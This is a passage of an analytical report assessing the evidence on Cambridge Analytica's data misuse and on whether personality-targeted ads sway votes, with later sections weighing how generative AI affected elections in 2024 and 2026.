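| UK Insolvency Service | Alexander Nix | Seven-year ban as a company director | Letting his companies offer potentially unethical services |
| FTC | Cambridge Analytica | Order to delete the app's data and stop misleading people about privacy | Deceiving Facebook users, and a false claim about a data transfer scheme |
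| FTC | Facebook | $5 billion penalty | Several privacy failings, including apps' continued access to friends' data |
| Canadian commissioners | AIQ | Recommendations, no fine | Inadequate consent and poor security |
| Canadian commissioners | Facebook | Finding that it broke privacy law | Disclosing data through Kogan's app |

The criminal case concerned a request for personal data and had little to do with Kogan. In January 2017 David Carroll, an American academic, asked the firm what data it held on him. It sent a spreadsheet but did not explain how it had produced the data, and it ignored the ICO's later order to reply in full. In January 2019 the company, through its administrators, pleaded guilty to failing to comply with that order. According to the ICO's *SCL Elections prosecuted for failing to comply with enforcement notice* (2019), the court added £6,000 in costs and a £170 surcharge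 to the fine. Denham's 2020 letter gives the fine as £18,000 and does not explain why this differs from the 2019 figure.

Nix was banned from being a company director over services his companies had offered, whether or not they provided them. LBC's *Ex-Cambridge Analytica boss banned from being a company director* reported that he signed an undertaking in which he did not dispute letting SCL Elections and associated companies market "potentially unethical services". According to City A.M., the Insolvency Service's examples included bribery, honey traps and campaigns to discourage people from voting.

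The US Federal Trade Commission's ruling against the company dealt most directly with the original scandal, and all five commissioners voted for it. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports that, by the commission's count, the app took data from 50 to 65 million Facebook friends of its users, as well as from the users themselves. The bankrupt company never responded, so nobody tested the evidence against a serious defence. The company had also claimed to belong to Privacy Shield, a scheme for legally moving personal data from Europe to the United States, after letting its certification lapse.

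Facebook paid far more than anyone else. Its British fine of £500,000 was the largest the law then allowed. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee recorded Facebook's revenue in the last quarter of 2018 as $16.9 billion, or about £500,000 every five minutes. Facebook appealed, arguing that the ICO had no evidence that anyone had shared British users' data with SCL/CA. Denham replied that this was beside the point, because Facebook had let developers harvest information without people's informed consent. Facebook later settled and paid. The $5 billion American penalty covered more than the Cambridge Analytica scandal, though it is often cited as the scandal's price. The FTC described the extra time Facebook gave existing apps, including Kogan's, as only "one part" of that case.

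### AggregateIQ and the report that never came

Lucas had a better argument about what Denham left out. In April 2019, Denham's office promised the committee a final report. MPs instead received a letter, and only after they wrote to ask what had happened to the report. Lucas called the investigation "shallow" and objected most to its treatment of AIQ, the contractor that SCL/CA and the Leave campaigns had both used.

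Facebook initially told the ICO that Vote Leave and BeLeave had used three of the same target audiences. This mattered because the Electoral Commission had already found that the two groups broke the law by working together on spending. AIQ said that a junior employee had made a mistake while setting up BeLeave's account and corrected it the next day, and that no advertisements had run as a result. The ICO accepted this and noted that AIQ's policy forbade sharing data between campaigns. The policy is weak evidence of what AIQ's staff did, and Denham did not publish any other evidence she relied on.

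The Canadian commissioners seemed to contradict Denham. Vote Leave's supporters had given the campaign their names and email addresses, which AIQ used to build custom and lookalike audiences on Facebook. The commissioners ruled that the supporters had never properly agreed to this. They and the ICO could both be right, because the commissioners were applying Canadian law to AIQ and the ICO was applying British law to the campaigns. Lucas was entitled to ask whether Denham agreed that consent was missing, and she did not say in her letter. But the dispute is about a campaign's use of its own supporters' email addresses, and it has no bearing on whether Kogan's personality scores were used in the referendum campaign.

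AIQ was certainly closer to SCL/CA than it admitted. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee heard that SCL provided roughly 80% of AIQ's revenue from 2013 to mid-2015 and paid Facebook about $270,000 directly for an AIQ advertising account in October 2014. Witnesses told the ICO that AIQ was in effect SCL's Canadian branch, but AIQ said it had turned down an invitation to become one. AIQ also said it had worked only with SCL and not with Cambridge Analytica, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found at least one case in which it received personal data directly from Cambridge Analytica.

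About two weeks after the letter, Brittany Kaiser released a draft agreement from 2015 headed "Cambridge Analytica in partnership with AIQ". Lucas argued in *Another Suppressed Report* (2021) that it cast doubt on the ICO's finding about Brexit. The agreement does undermine AIQ's account of itself, but it is weak evidence about the referendum because it was a draft and concerned the American presidential election.

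The committee's own evidence had a similar weakness. Much of it came from AIQ computer code that Chris Vickery, a security researcher, found unprotected online in March 2018. The files contained passwords and keys to databases on more than 35 million people, which was a serious security failure. They also held a project named "Brexit Sync" and scripts for attaching Facebook account numbers to British voters' profiles. The MPs concluded from these that AIQ had handled and shared British citizens' data during the referendum. The code showed what AIQ's tools could do, but the committee conceded that it did not know how far AIQ had used many of them.

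The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee questioned Denham in January 2021, in a hearing published as *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2021). She said the letter completed a series of three earlier reports, and that her office had found no close relationship between AIQ and Cambridge Analytica at the time of the referendum. When asked for the analysis behind this, she offered a private briefing. When asked whether Facebook had come back to audit the firm's servers, as Mark Zuckerberg had promised American senators, she said the answer was part of an unpublished agreement with Facebook.

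Nobody has produced evidence that SCL/CA's data influenced the referendum, and Denham's conclusion is probably correct. But her office asked the public to accept a negative finding on a bitterly disputed vote without showing its reasoning, and she should have expected people who suspected a cover-up to keep suspecting one.

### Voters marked "Deterrence"

Four days before Denham signed her letter, Britain's Channel 4 News reported on a database of almost 200 million American voters that the Trump campaign's digital team had used in 2016. Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues had obtained the database and described it in *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting*. The digital team included staff from Cambridge Analytica and the Republican National Committee. An algorithm had sorted millions of people in 16 contested states into eight groups for advertising, one of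 which was named "Deterrence". The campaign's chief data scientist later publicly described that group as people the campaign "hope don't show up to vote".

The group contained 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people made up 32% of the population and 61% of those marked "Deterrence". In North Carolina the figures were 22% and 46%, and in Wisconsin 5.4% and 17%. The category would be no more defensible if race was not an input, but this pattern could have arisen without it. Black Americans vote heavily for Democrats, so an algorithm looking for Clinton supporters who might stay at home would pick out many of them.

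It is much less clear what the campaign did with the label. The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* reported that Trump's re-election campaign called the broadcast "fake news", and that an aide who handled data in 2016 said the campaign had not used the material. Parscale had said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that the campaign ran nothing aimed at African Americans. But Rabkin and colleagues cited a confidential Cambridge Analytica document recording $55,000 spent in Georgia to show African Americans a video of Hillary Clinton talking about "super predators". Parscale's denial is hard to reconcile with that document. However, Facebook kept no public archive of political advertisements in 2016, and the reporters acknowledged that they could not establish how the campaign had targeted the "Deterrence" group on Facebook.

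They also noted that Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Clarke that advertising was very unlikely to have worked on such a scale. Other plausible causes of the decline include Clinton being less popular than Barack Obama, restrictive voting laws and the removal of polling stations.

The broadcasters' account of the "Deterrence" group did not depend on personality scores. A campaign can label millions of citizens as people it would prefer not to vote using little more than party, race and voting history. Someone who dismissed the whole affair because psychographics was oversold would miss this. Lucas had some grounds to complain that Denham's letter did not mention the group.

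### What the files settle about the five claims

It is established that the firm misused data. Regulators in three countries examined the collection or use of Kogan's data, and all found fault with it. The main qualification is that SCL/CA collapsed before anyone could fine it for this, so it never had to defend itself properly.

The files don't settle whether the data revealed personality. The firm had personality scores for about 30 million people, but its own staff doubted them, and the ICO expected them to be much less accurate for people who had not taken the quiz. No regulator published a comparison of the scores with people's own answers.

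**Matched messages persuade more.** None of the regulators tested this.

**Campaigns used such messages.** Some American campaigns did, at least to the extent that personality scores were used to help decide who saw an advertisement. The Canadian evidence for this is good and covers work between 2014 and 2016. The ICO could neither confirm nor rule out the suspicion that Trump's general election campaign used Kogan's data. It found no evidence that the data was used in the referendum.

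The files do not show that the messages changed the result of the Brexit referendum or the election Trump won. For Brexit, there is no evidence that SCL/CA even sent British voters messages based on Kogan's data. For Trump's victory, the files contain no estimate of how many votes the messages moved. A seized server could hardly have supplied one, because only experiments on voters could show whether matching a message to personality gains enough votes to matter.

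## Experiments on personality-tailored ads and on campaign advertising

SCL/CA sold its services on the assumption that Facebook likes reveal personality and that ads matched to a person's personality win votes that unmatched ads would not. Researchers have tested the claim about likes many times, and it holds up fairly well for large groups but much less well for individuals. There is less evidence on matched ads. They have sold somewhat more beauty products, and people rate matched political messages as slightly more persuasive, but nobody has shown in an experiment that personality matching changed how people voted.

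### What likes reveal about one person

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published the best-known study of Facebook likes. They had data on about 58,000 volunteers who had taken psychological tests and shared their likes. They built a table with a row for each person, a column for each of about 55,000 likes, and a 1 wherever someone had liked something. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains that they reduced the columns to 100 components with a standard technique, singular value decomposition, and predicted people's characteristics from those. A component is roughly a shared taste, a pattern of likes that tend to occur together.

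The predictions correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for each of the other traits. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Azucar and colleagues that found similar correlations, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

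In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell made a more famous comparison. They asked participants' Facebook friends to fill in a short personality questionnaire about them, and had a model predict the participants' personalities from their likes. They then compared both with the participants' own answers. The correlation was 0.49 for the friends and 0.56 for the model. With about 10 likes the model did as well as a work colleague, and with about 300 it did as well as a spouse. These results made the model sound uncanny, but they also mean that friends and spouses are not very good at this task.

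A correlation of 0.4 is respectable in psychology but still leaves a lot of guesswork about any one person. Suppose a campaign only wants to know whether a voter is more or less anxious than average. A coin toss would be right half the time. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.3 would be right about 60% of the time, one with 0.4 about 63%, and one with 0.56 about 69%. SCL/CA's model may well have done worse, since the ICO doubted its accuracy for people who had not taken the quiz.

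A campaign can classify voters more accurately by acting only on the most extreme predictions. With a correlation of 0.4 between predicted and actual scores, about 77% of the people in the top tenth of predicted scores are above average on the trait. But the campaign would then have no tailored ads for most voters.

Likes predicted some other facts much better. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the 2013 model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. A prediction of party is more useful to a campaign than a personality score, though in many American states the campaign can look up party registration.

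### Advertising make-up, crosswords and a puzzle game

The most cited evidence that matching ads to personality works comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three real advertising campaigns, mainly on Facebook, which together reached about 3.7 million people.

Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers used likes as a stand-in. They searched a database of users who had taken a personality test for likes whose fans scored unusually high or low on a trait. "Stargate" and "Computers" stood for introversion, for example, and "Making People Laugh" for extraversion. They then asked Facebook to show the advertisement to people associated with at least one of the likes selected for a trait, without calculating a personality score for any of them.

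The largest campaign was for a British beauty retailer and ran for a week among women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and the researchers aimed both sets at both audiences. The campaign reached 3,129,993 people and led to 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. Women in the groups targeted with advertisements matching their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women in the mismatched groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.90.

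The second campaign used the same crossed design to advertise a crossword app, but tailored the ads to openness. The third advertised a bubble-shooting game. Its maker already advertised to fans of similar games, who turned out to be introverted on average, so the researchers compared the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day?").

| Product | People reached | Comparison | Clicks | Purchases or installs |
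|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | Matched and mismatched on extraversion | No difference | 54% more |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | Matched and mismatched on openness | 38% more | 31% more |
| Bubble game | 534,250 | Gentle text and usual text | 30% more | 15% more |

Matz and colleagues summarised their results as up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases when ads were matched to personality, but the two figures come from different campaigns. In the beauty retailer's campaign, where matching had its largest effect on sales, it had no effect on clicks.

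The percentages are also large partly because hardly anyone bought anything. In the beauty campaign, about 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after a matched advertisement and about 10 in every 100,000 after a mismatched one, a difference of one sale for roughly every 19,000 women reached. The retailer still benefited, because the cost per sale from the extraverted advertisements fell from £15.93 to £8.32 when they were shown to a matching audience.

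In the crossword experiment, people low in openness installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the matching advertisement (0.96% against 0.41%). People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the mismatched one (0.53% against 0.48%), a gap that could easily be chance. If matching worked in general, it should have helped in both groups.

Matz and colleagues pointed out that they had used only one like per person, so a company with someone's full history might do better. That is plausible, but they also chose the likes with the most extreme scores, and professional designers or copywriters produced a separate version of the ad for each type of person. A campaign that tries to reach everyone has to deal with many people whose scores are near the middle.

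### Who Facebook chose to show the advertisements to

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter to the journal that the campaigns were not properly randomised. An advertiser picks an audience, but Facebook decides who in it sees each advertisement and favours people it expects to respond. Different advertisements therefore reach different mixes of people, which Braun and Schwartz (2024) call "divergent delivery". According to *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), this makes it impossible to separate the effect of an advertisement from the effect of the platform's choice of viewers.

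Suppose Facebook shows the quiet make-up ad mostly to introverts who shop online every week, and the loud one mostly to introverts who rarely buy anything. The quiet ad will then sell more to introverts, even if matching ads to personality has no effect.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues accepted in their *Reply to Eckles et al* that such algorithms could threaten field studies in general, but thought they were unlikely to explain these results. The crossed design does partly protect the results. If Facebook had found keener shoppers for the quiet advertisement in both audiences, the comparison would cancel that out. To produce a false result, Facebook would have had to find better customers specifically where advertisement and audience matched. That is less likely but quite possible, because Facebook chose who saw the advertisement separately for each of the four groups.

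In the crossword experiment, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matching advertisement and only 8,926 saw the other one. Budgets or timing could explain the gap, but nobody outside Facebook can tell whether the two groups were otherwise alike. The bubble game is the weakest case because it had no second audience. The gentle text may simply have been better, although further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggested that this was not the whole explanation.

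In a separate letter, marketing researchers Byron Sharp, Nick Danenberg and Steven Bellman questioned how solid the effects were. Matz and colleagues replied that they were robust. The retailer's sales support that reply, since a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But the missing effect on clicks and the lopsided crossword result make it hard to say when matching will help, which a campaign would need to know before paying for it.

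The purchases were real and are good evidence that the matched groups bought more, but how much of the difference came from personality is much less certain. None of the three campaigns measured a vote or a political opinion, and there are good reasons to expect people to be harder to persuade in politics. A woman who sees a make-up advertisement has probably not spent years opposing the brand, and no rival is spending millions to tell her that its maker is dishonest.

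### Political messages

*Inside the Voter's Mind* (Krotzek, 2019) tested personality matching on an advertisement for a candidate. Krotzek gave 199 American adults a personality test, randomly assigned them to one of five conditions and asked what they thought of the candidate. People felt warmer towards the candidate when the message suited their personality, but were not significantly more likely to say they would vote for the candidate. With only about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect, so it is weak evidence either way.

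*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four larger studies in Britain. The researchers took ten real political advertisements from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how much the text of each would appeal to people high in openness. Participants completed an openness questionnaire and rated each advertisement's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested whether ratings fell as the gap between the participant's openness score and the advertisement's grew.

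The ratings fell, but only slightly. For each standard deviation of mismatch (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), they dropped by 0.07 among 440 people and by 0.08 when the researchers repeated the study with 804. However, the ten advertisements differed in subject as well as style, so someone high in openness might have preferred one because of the policy it supported.

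The other two studies dealt with this problem by having GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite each advertisement in two versions, for people high and low in openness, and randomly choosing which version each participant saw. The effect shrank to 0.01 with GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 0.03 with ChatGPT. Either style matters less than subject, or the two versions of each advertisement were too similar. These were early models, but *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies released up to October 2025, found mixed results for personalised messages from newer chatbots too.

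Simchon and colleagues knew each person's openness from a questionnaire, whereas a campaign would have to guess it. They also asked people to rate the advertisements and did not measure whether the advertisements changed their minds. They defended this choice by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. The ratings are therefore worth collecting, but they are a rough guide to votes.

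The best evidence they cited for matching in general was a review of 702 experimental tests by Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues. It found a correlation of 0.17 between matching a message to people's motivations and its persuasive effect. Matching therefore probably has some effect, but a correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the variation in how people respond.

Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues (2023) tested a more practical kind of targeting, with opinions on policy as the outcome. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes how they did it:

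1. They showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements for it. The policies were a proposed immigration law, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, and a universal basic income.
2. They trained a model on the results to predict which video would work best on which kind of person.
3. They recruited over 5,000 new people and randomly gave them the basic information, a video picked at random, the video that had done best overall, or the one the model picked for them. The model used between one and four facts about each person, such as party, age, ideology or moral values.

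In the main test, choosing each person's video by one fact about them, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single video. Using more facts did not increase the advantage. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. "It's clearly not mind control," Rand said, although he thought campaigns that don't target at all may be wasting some of their persuasive power.

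This weakens SCL/CA's pitch, though it wasn't a test of personality scores. If most of the benefit of targeting comes from knowing a voter's party, a campaign can get that benefit from the voter file it already has.

Campaigns also have trouble predicting which advertisements will persuade voters. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They had the complete archive, so disappointing results were not left out. Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were poor at predicting which ones would. A firm that writes messages to fit a theory of personality faces the same difficulty. The sensible solution is to test the messages, but Trump campaign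 staff told reporters that SCL/CA was reluctant to do so.

### How much campaigns move voters

If an ordinary advertisement has a tiny effect, making it 50% more effective still leaves the effect tiny. The evidence on ordinary campaigning therefore limits how much matching ads to personality could plausibly have achieved.

Political scientists have run many field experiments in which a real campaign contacts some voters and leaves a randomly chosen group alone. In 2018 two of them pooled 40 such experiments from American general elections and added nine of their own. The average effect on candidate choice was zero in both sets. Contact seemed to persuade people in only two situations. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when a campaign contacted voters long before election day and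 the effect was measured immediately, but that effect faded. Most of these experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, so they are less informative about online advertising.

Over 29 weeks of the 2016 campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched either presidential campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. The political advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was about 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effects were similarly small regardless of who made the advertisement or who watched it.

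Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, described this whole body of research as finding "small and uniform effects". Uniform effects weaken the case for targeting as much as small ones do, because a campaign gains little by choosing who sees an advertisement that moves everyone by about the same amount.

Two large experiments from the 2020 election tested social media advertising. In one, the progressive group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Trump. The experiment included two million persuadable voters in five closely contested states, with a random control group. Official records showed no overall change in turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant.

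In the other, published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from people's feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. They studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom kept seeing the advertisements. They found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge. They removed both sides' advertisements at once, so they could have missed effects that cancelled out. They also found that presidential campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters, often to ask for money.

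The main evidence on the other side concerns advertisements meant to keep people from voting. For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) installed a tracking tool on the devices of about 13,500 consenting Americans. It recorded every advertisement they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers identified 59,771 appearances of advertisements that urged people to boycott the election, misled them about voting, promoted third-party candidates or attacked their own side's candidate. All came from groups that had not reported their spending, including the Russian Internet Research Agency.

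People who saw these advertisements were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than people who did not, after the researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics such as race, income and past voting. The gap was 17.3 percentage points among non-white voters in counties with a non-white majority in closely contested states. Those voters had also received the most advertisements. Kim and colleagues argued that averages over the whole population can hide effects on the people a campaign targets, and cited the Acronym experiment as an example.

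That is a fair criticism of relying on averages, but the turnout figures need caution because nobody assigned these advertisements at random. Kim and colleagues argued that they avoided a common source of bias because targeting, rather than people's own choices, determines who sees advertisements. But targeting creates its own bias if sponsors and Facebook pick people who were already less likely to vote. Two of the researchers' comparisons were also inconclusive. Turnout among people who saw the suppression advertisements did not differ significantly from turnout among people who saw only other political advertisements, or among people who saw none.

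The researchers also converted the 1.86-percentage-point difference into about 4.7 million lost votes. That figure appears to assume that all of the roughly 250 million Americans of voting age saw such an advertisement. Even if the effect is real, it came from targeting by race and place, so it does not show that personality scores work. It does make the "Deterrence" label in the Trump campaign's database harder to dismiss as harmless.

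### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign shows an online ad to a million voters, and a plain version persuades 0.2% of them. Suppose the campaign then makes two versions for two personality types. The matching version persuades 0.3% of the voters who see it, and the wrong version persuades 0.1%. The campaign guesses a voter's type correctly 60% of the time, which is about what a correlation of 0.3 allows.

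- The plain advertisement wins 0.2% of 1,000,000 voters, or 2,000 votes.
- The 600,000 voters who get the right version supply an extra 0.1%, or 600 votes.
- The 400,000 who get the wrong version cost the campaign 0.1%, or 400 votes.
- Matching therefore adds 200 votes, for a total of 2,200.

More generally, if *N* is the number of voters reached, *e* the plain advertisement's effect, *g* the proportional gain from a correct match (and loss from a wrong one) and *p* the share of correct guesses, then:

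extra votes = *N* × *e* × *g* × (2*p* − 1)

The last term accounts for much of the reduction. At 60% accuracy it equals 0.2, so wrong guesses remove four-fifths of the benefit of perfect knowledge. Each row below changes one feature of the original example.

| Change | Votes from the plain advertisement | Votes added by matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 200 |
| Guesses are right 50% of the time | 2,000 | 0 |
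| Guesses are right 70% of the time | 2,000 | 400 |
| Guesses are always right | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| A wrong match does no harm | 2,000 | 600 |
| A wrong match costs twice as much | 2,000 | −200 |
| The plain advertisement moves 0.7% | 7,000 | 700 |
| Only the 200,000 voters with the most extreme predictions see it, and 77% of guesses are right | 400 | 108 |

The harm from a wrong match matters a great deal, and researchers probably know less about it than about any other input. Showing the advertisement only to people whose personalities are clearest makes the guesses more accurate but wins fewer votes, because so few people see it.

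Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes, Wisconsin by 22,748 and Pennsylvania by 44,292, and Hillary Clinton needed all three states to become president. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so about 38,900 switches, divided correctly among the three states, would have been enough. If the campaign had reached all of the roughly 13.9 million people who voted there, matching would have added about 2,800 votes on the original assumptions. With a plain effect of 0.7%, it would have added about 19,500 votes at 70% accuracy, half of what was needed, and about 48,800 with perfect guesses, enough to change the result. So matching could have decided the election only on assumptions well beyond what the experiments support.

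The gap is wider for the Brexit referendum. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes out of 33.6 million. Under the original assumptions, personality-matched advertisements that reached every voter would have added about 6,700 votes.

A weakness of this calculation is that it treats matching as a multiple of the plain advertisement's effect, so matching adds nothing if the plain advertisement has no effect. A matched message might still persuade someone whom a plain one would not. Nobody has measured such an effect on votes, but the experiments do not rule out a small one.

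### Small effects in close elections

Defenders of the stronger claims often reply that even a tiny effect can decide a close election. Simchon and colleagues made a similar argument. In a simulation of 100,000 people, they estimated that matching ads to personality would push 2,490 of them past the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale, and they noted that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections.

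But people can move past the midpoint of a rating scale without changing their vote. The simulation implies that matching alone has an effect of about 2.5 percentage points. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that seeing a presidential advertisement at all had an effect of about 0.7 points, and they could not be sure it was above zero. It would be surprising if adjusting a message's style had three times the effect of the message itself.

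The argument about close elections is still arithmetically correct. About 5,400 people switching sides would have changed the result in Michigan, and matched advertisements might have moved some of them. But a rally or the FBI director's letter about Clinton's emails, sent eleven days before the vote, might have done the same, so the thin margin is no reason to credit the advertisements in particular.

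It also gives a campaign no particular reason to buy personality scores. In the original example, the plain advertisement wins ten times as many votes as personality matching adds. The campaign could win the same 200 extra votes by showing the plain version to another 100,000 people, without collecting anyone's likes or paying for a second version.

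## Later warnings about AI and elections, and how they turned out

In 2023 and 2024, politicians, journalists and AI experts warned that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) would wreck elections. Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in those years, which soon tested the warnings. Researchers found few AI fakes and no election that AI had demonstrably decided. But over the next two years, other researchers found that chatbots can change people's political opinions in conversation, and that by 2026 they were better at it than skilled human persuaders.

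### The forecasts

Commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" in which "elections get screwed up". MIT Technology Review's *AI’s impact on elections is being overblown* collected these forecasts and disputed them before the election year was over. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) of politicians to "an atomic bomb", as Calvet-Bademunt recounted for the Future of Free Speech. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were also significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion.

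*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), the fullest review of the subject, includes that survey and sorts the warnings into six arguments. Three are that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and personalise it. The other three are that people would get bad election information from chatbots, stop believing genuine recordings, and trust AI companions that could then manipulate them.

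Simon and Altay thought the personalisation argument was probably popular because of stories about Cambridge Analytica. A campaign in 2016 could not afford to write a separate message for every voter, but a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) can do so for almost nothing. Generative AI removed this practical objection to SCL/CA's pitch, but that is not evidence that matched messages work.

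Like the SCL/CA story, the forecast combined several claims: people would use AI to make political fakes, many voters would see them, the fakes would change minds, and this would decide elections. By 2024 the first claim was plainly true.

### What researchers counted

Simon and Altay gathered counts from several countries and organisations.

| Place or organisation | What people counted | AI-made content |
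|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| UK general election | Viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| EU and French elections | The same | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation | Under 1% |
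| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

Some individual cases were serious. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording suggesting that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud went viral. He lost to a pro-Russian rival. Nobody measured how many votes the recording moved, and Slovak voters already had reasons to support the winner, including distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia. Some people still called it the first election swung by a deepfake, making the same mistake as those who had treated Trump's victory as proof of SCL/CA's power.

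Libertarian Guide's *AI Isn’t Destabilizing Elections* reported that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan separately examined 78 pieces of AI-made political content from elections around the world, using a collection kept by *WIRED* magazine. Half were not deceptive. The makers of the deceptive half could have produced similar content cheaply without AI, for example by mislabelling an old photograph.

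In at least one case, a viral claim wrongly called real photographs AI fakes. The photographs showed a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at her plane, and thousands of people had been there. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted the irony that this followed months of warnings about AI deception. Once people know that recordings can be faked, a dishonest politician can deny a real one, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend."

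### Why the wave of fakes did not matter more

Simon and Altay's main explanation is that lies were already plentiful. Anyone could caption a photograph wrongly, slow down a video or make something up, and people who wanted such material could easily find it. A more realistic fake adds little if its audience was happy with a crude one. A fake also has to compete for attention with everything else on a voter's phone, and most people get their political news from a few sources they already know. The general evidence that campaign advertising has very small effects on votes also suggested that fakes would have little effect.

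They had further objections to personalisation. A campaign still has to pay a platform to deliver each message, however little it costs to write. Data on individual voters is often incomplete or out of date, and voters tend to dislike messages that seem too closely tailored to them. Habit also limits how campaigns use AI. A report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that most campaign teams in 2024 used AI for dull jobs such as drafting emails, and that many staff did not know how to do anything more ambitious with it.

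Some of these reasons will last longer than others. Voters' limited attention is probably permanent. Campaign staff can learn to use AI within a year or two, so their inexperience was a poor basis for predictions beyond the next election.

### How much an undetected effect can hide

Simon and Altay had doubted the forecasts since 2023, so they were partly judging their own prediction, but they took the counts from other people. They acknowledged that researchers needed "(much) better data" before drawing firm conclusions. They argued that a catastrophe would have left traces, such as large gaps between polls and results, and that nobody had found any.

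This reasoning is strong evidence against an Armageddon but much weaker evidence against small effects. Polls commonly miss the result by two or three percentage points, so they could not detect a shift of half a point, even if it decided a close race. The counts are also a poor guide to influence, because they only measure how much of the misinformation noticed by fact-checkers came from AI. If a voter asked a chatbot about a candidate and got a slanted answer, nobody would have recorded it. Simon and Altay accepted that the evidence could not exclude "more subtle forms of AI influence".

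Campaigns also rarely used AI to persuade people in 2024. The evidence from that year supports the conclusion that AI had little effect on those elections, but it cannot show what effect AI would have if campaigns used it heavily.

### AI-made advertisements in 2026

American campaigns used AI much more in the midterm elections of November 2026. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had described the results as "weird" in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the $187 million was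 more than 3,000 times the spending of the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads in 2024.

Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of the ads. One common use was to show opponents beside unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to *The New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, which Franz and Ridout attribute to a patchwork of state laws.

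The people who predicted that campaigns would adopt AI were therefore right, although it happened about two years later than they predicted. Spending totals don't show whether the ads won votes. An AI-made video is still a video advertisement, and experimenters have found that such advertisements sway very few voters. It may be cheaper to make and nastier to watch. Showing an opponent in a scene that never happened is also deceptive, even if it changes no votes.

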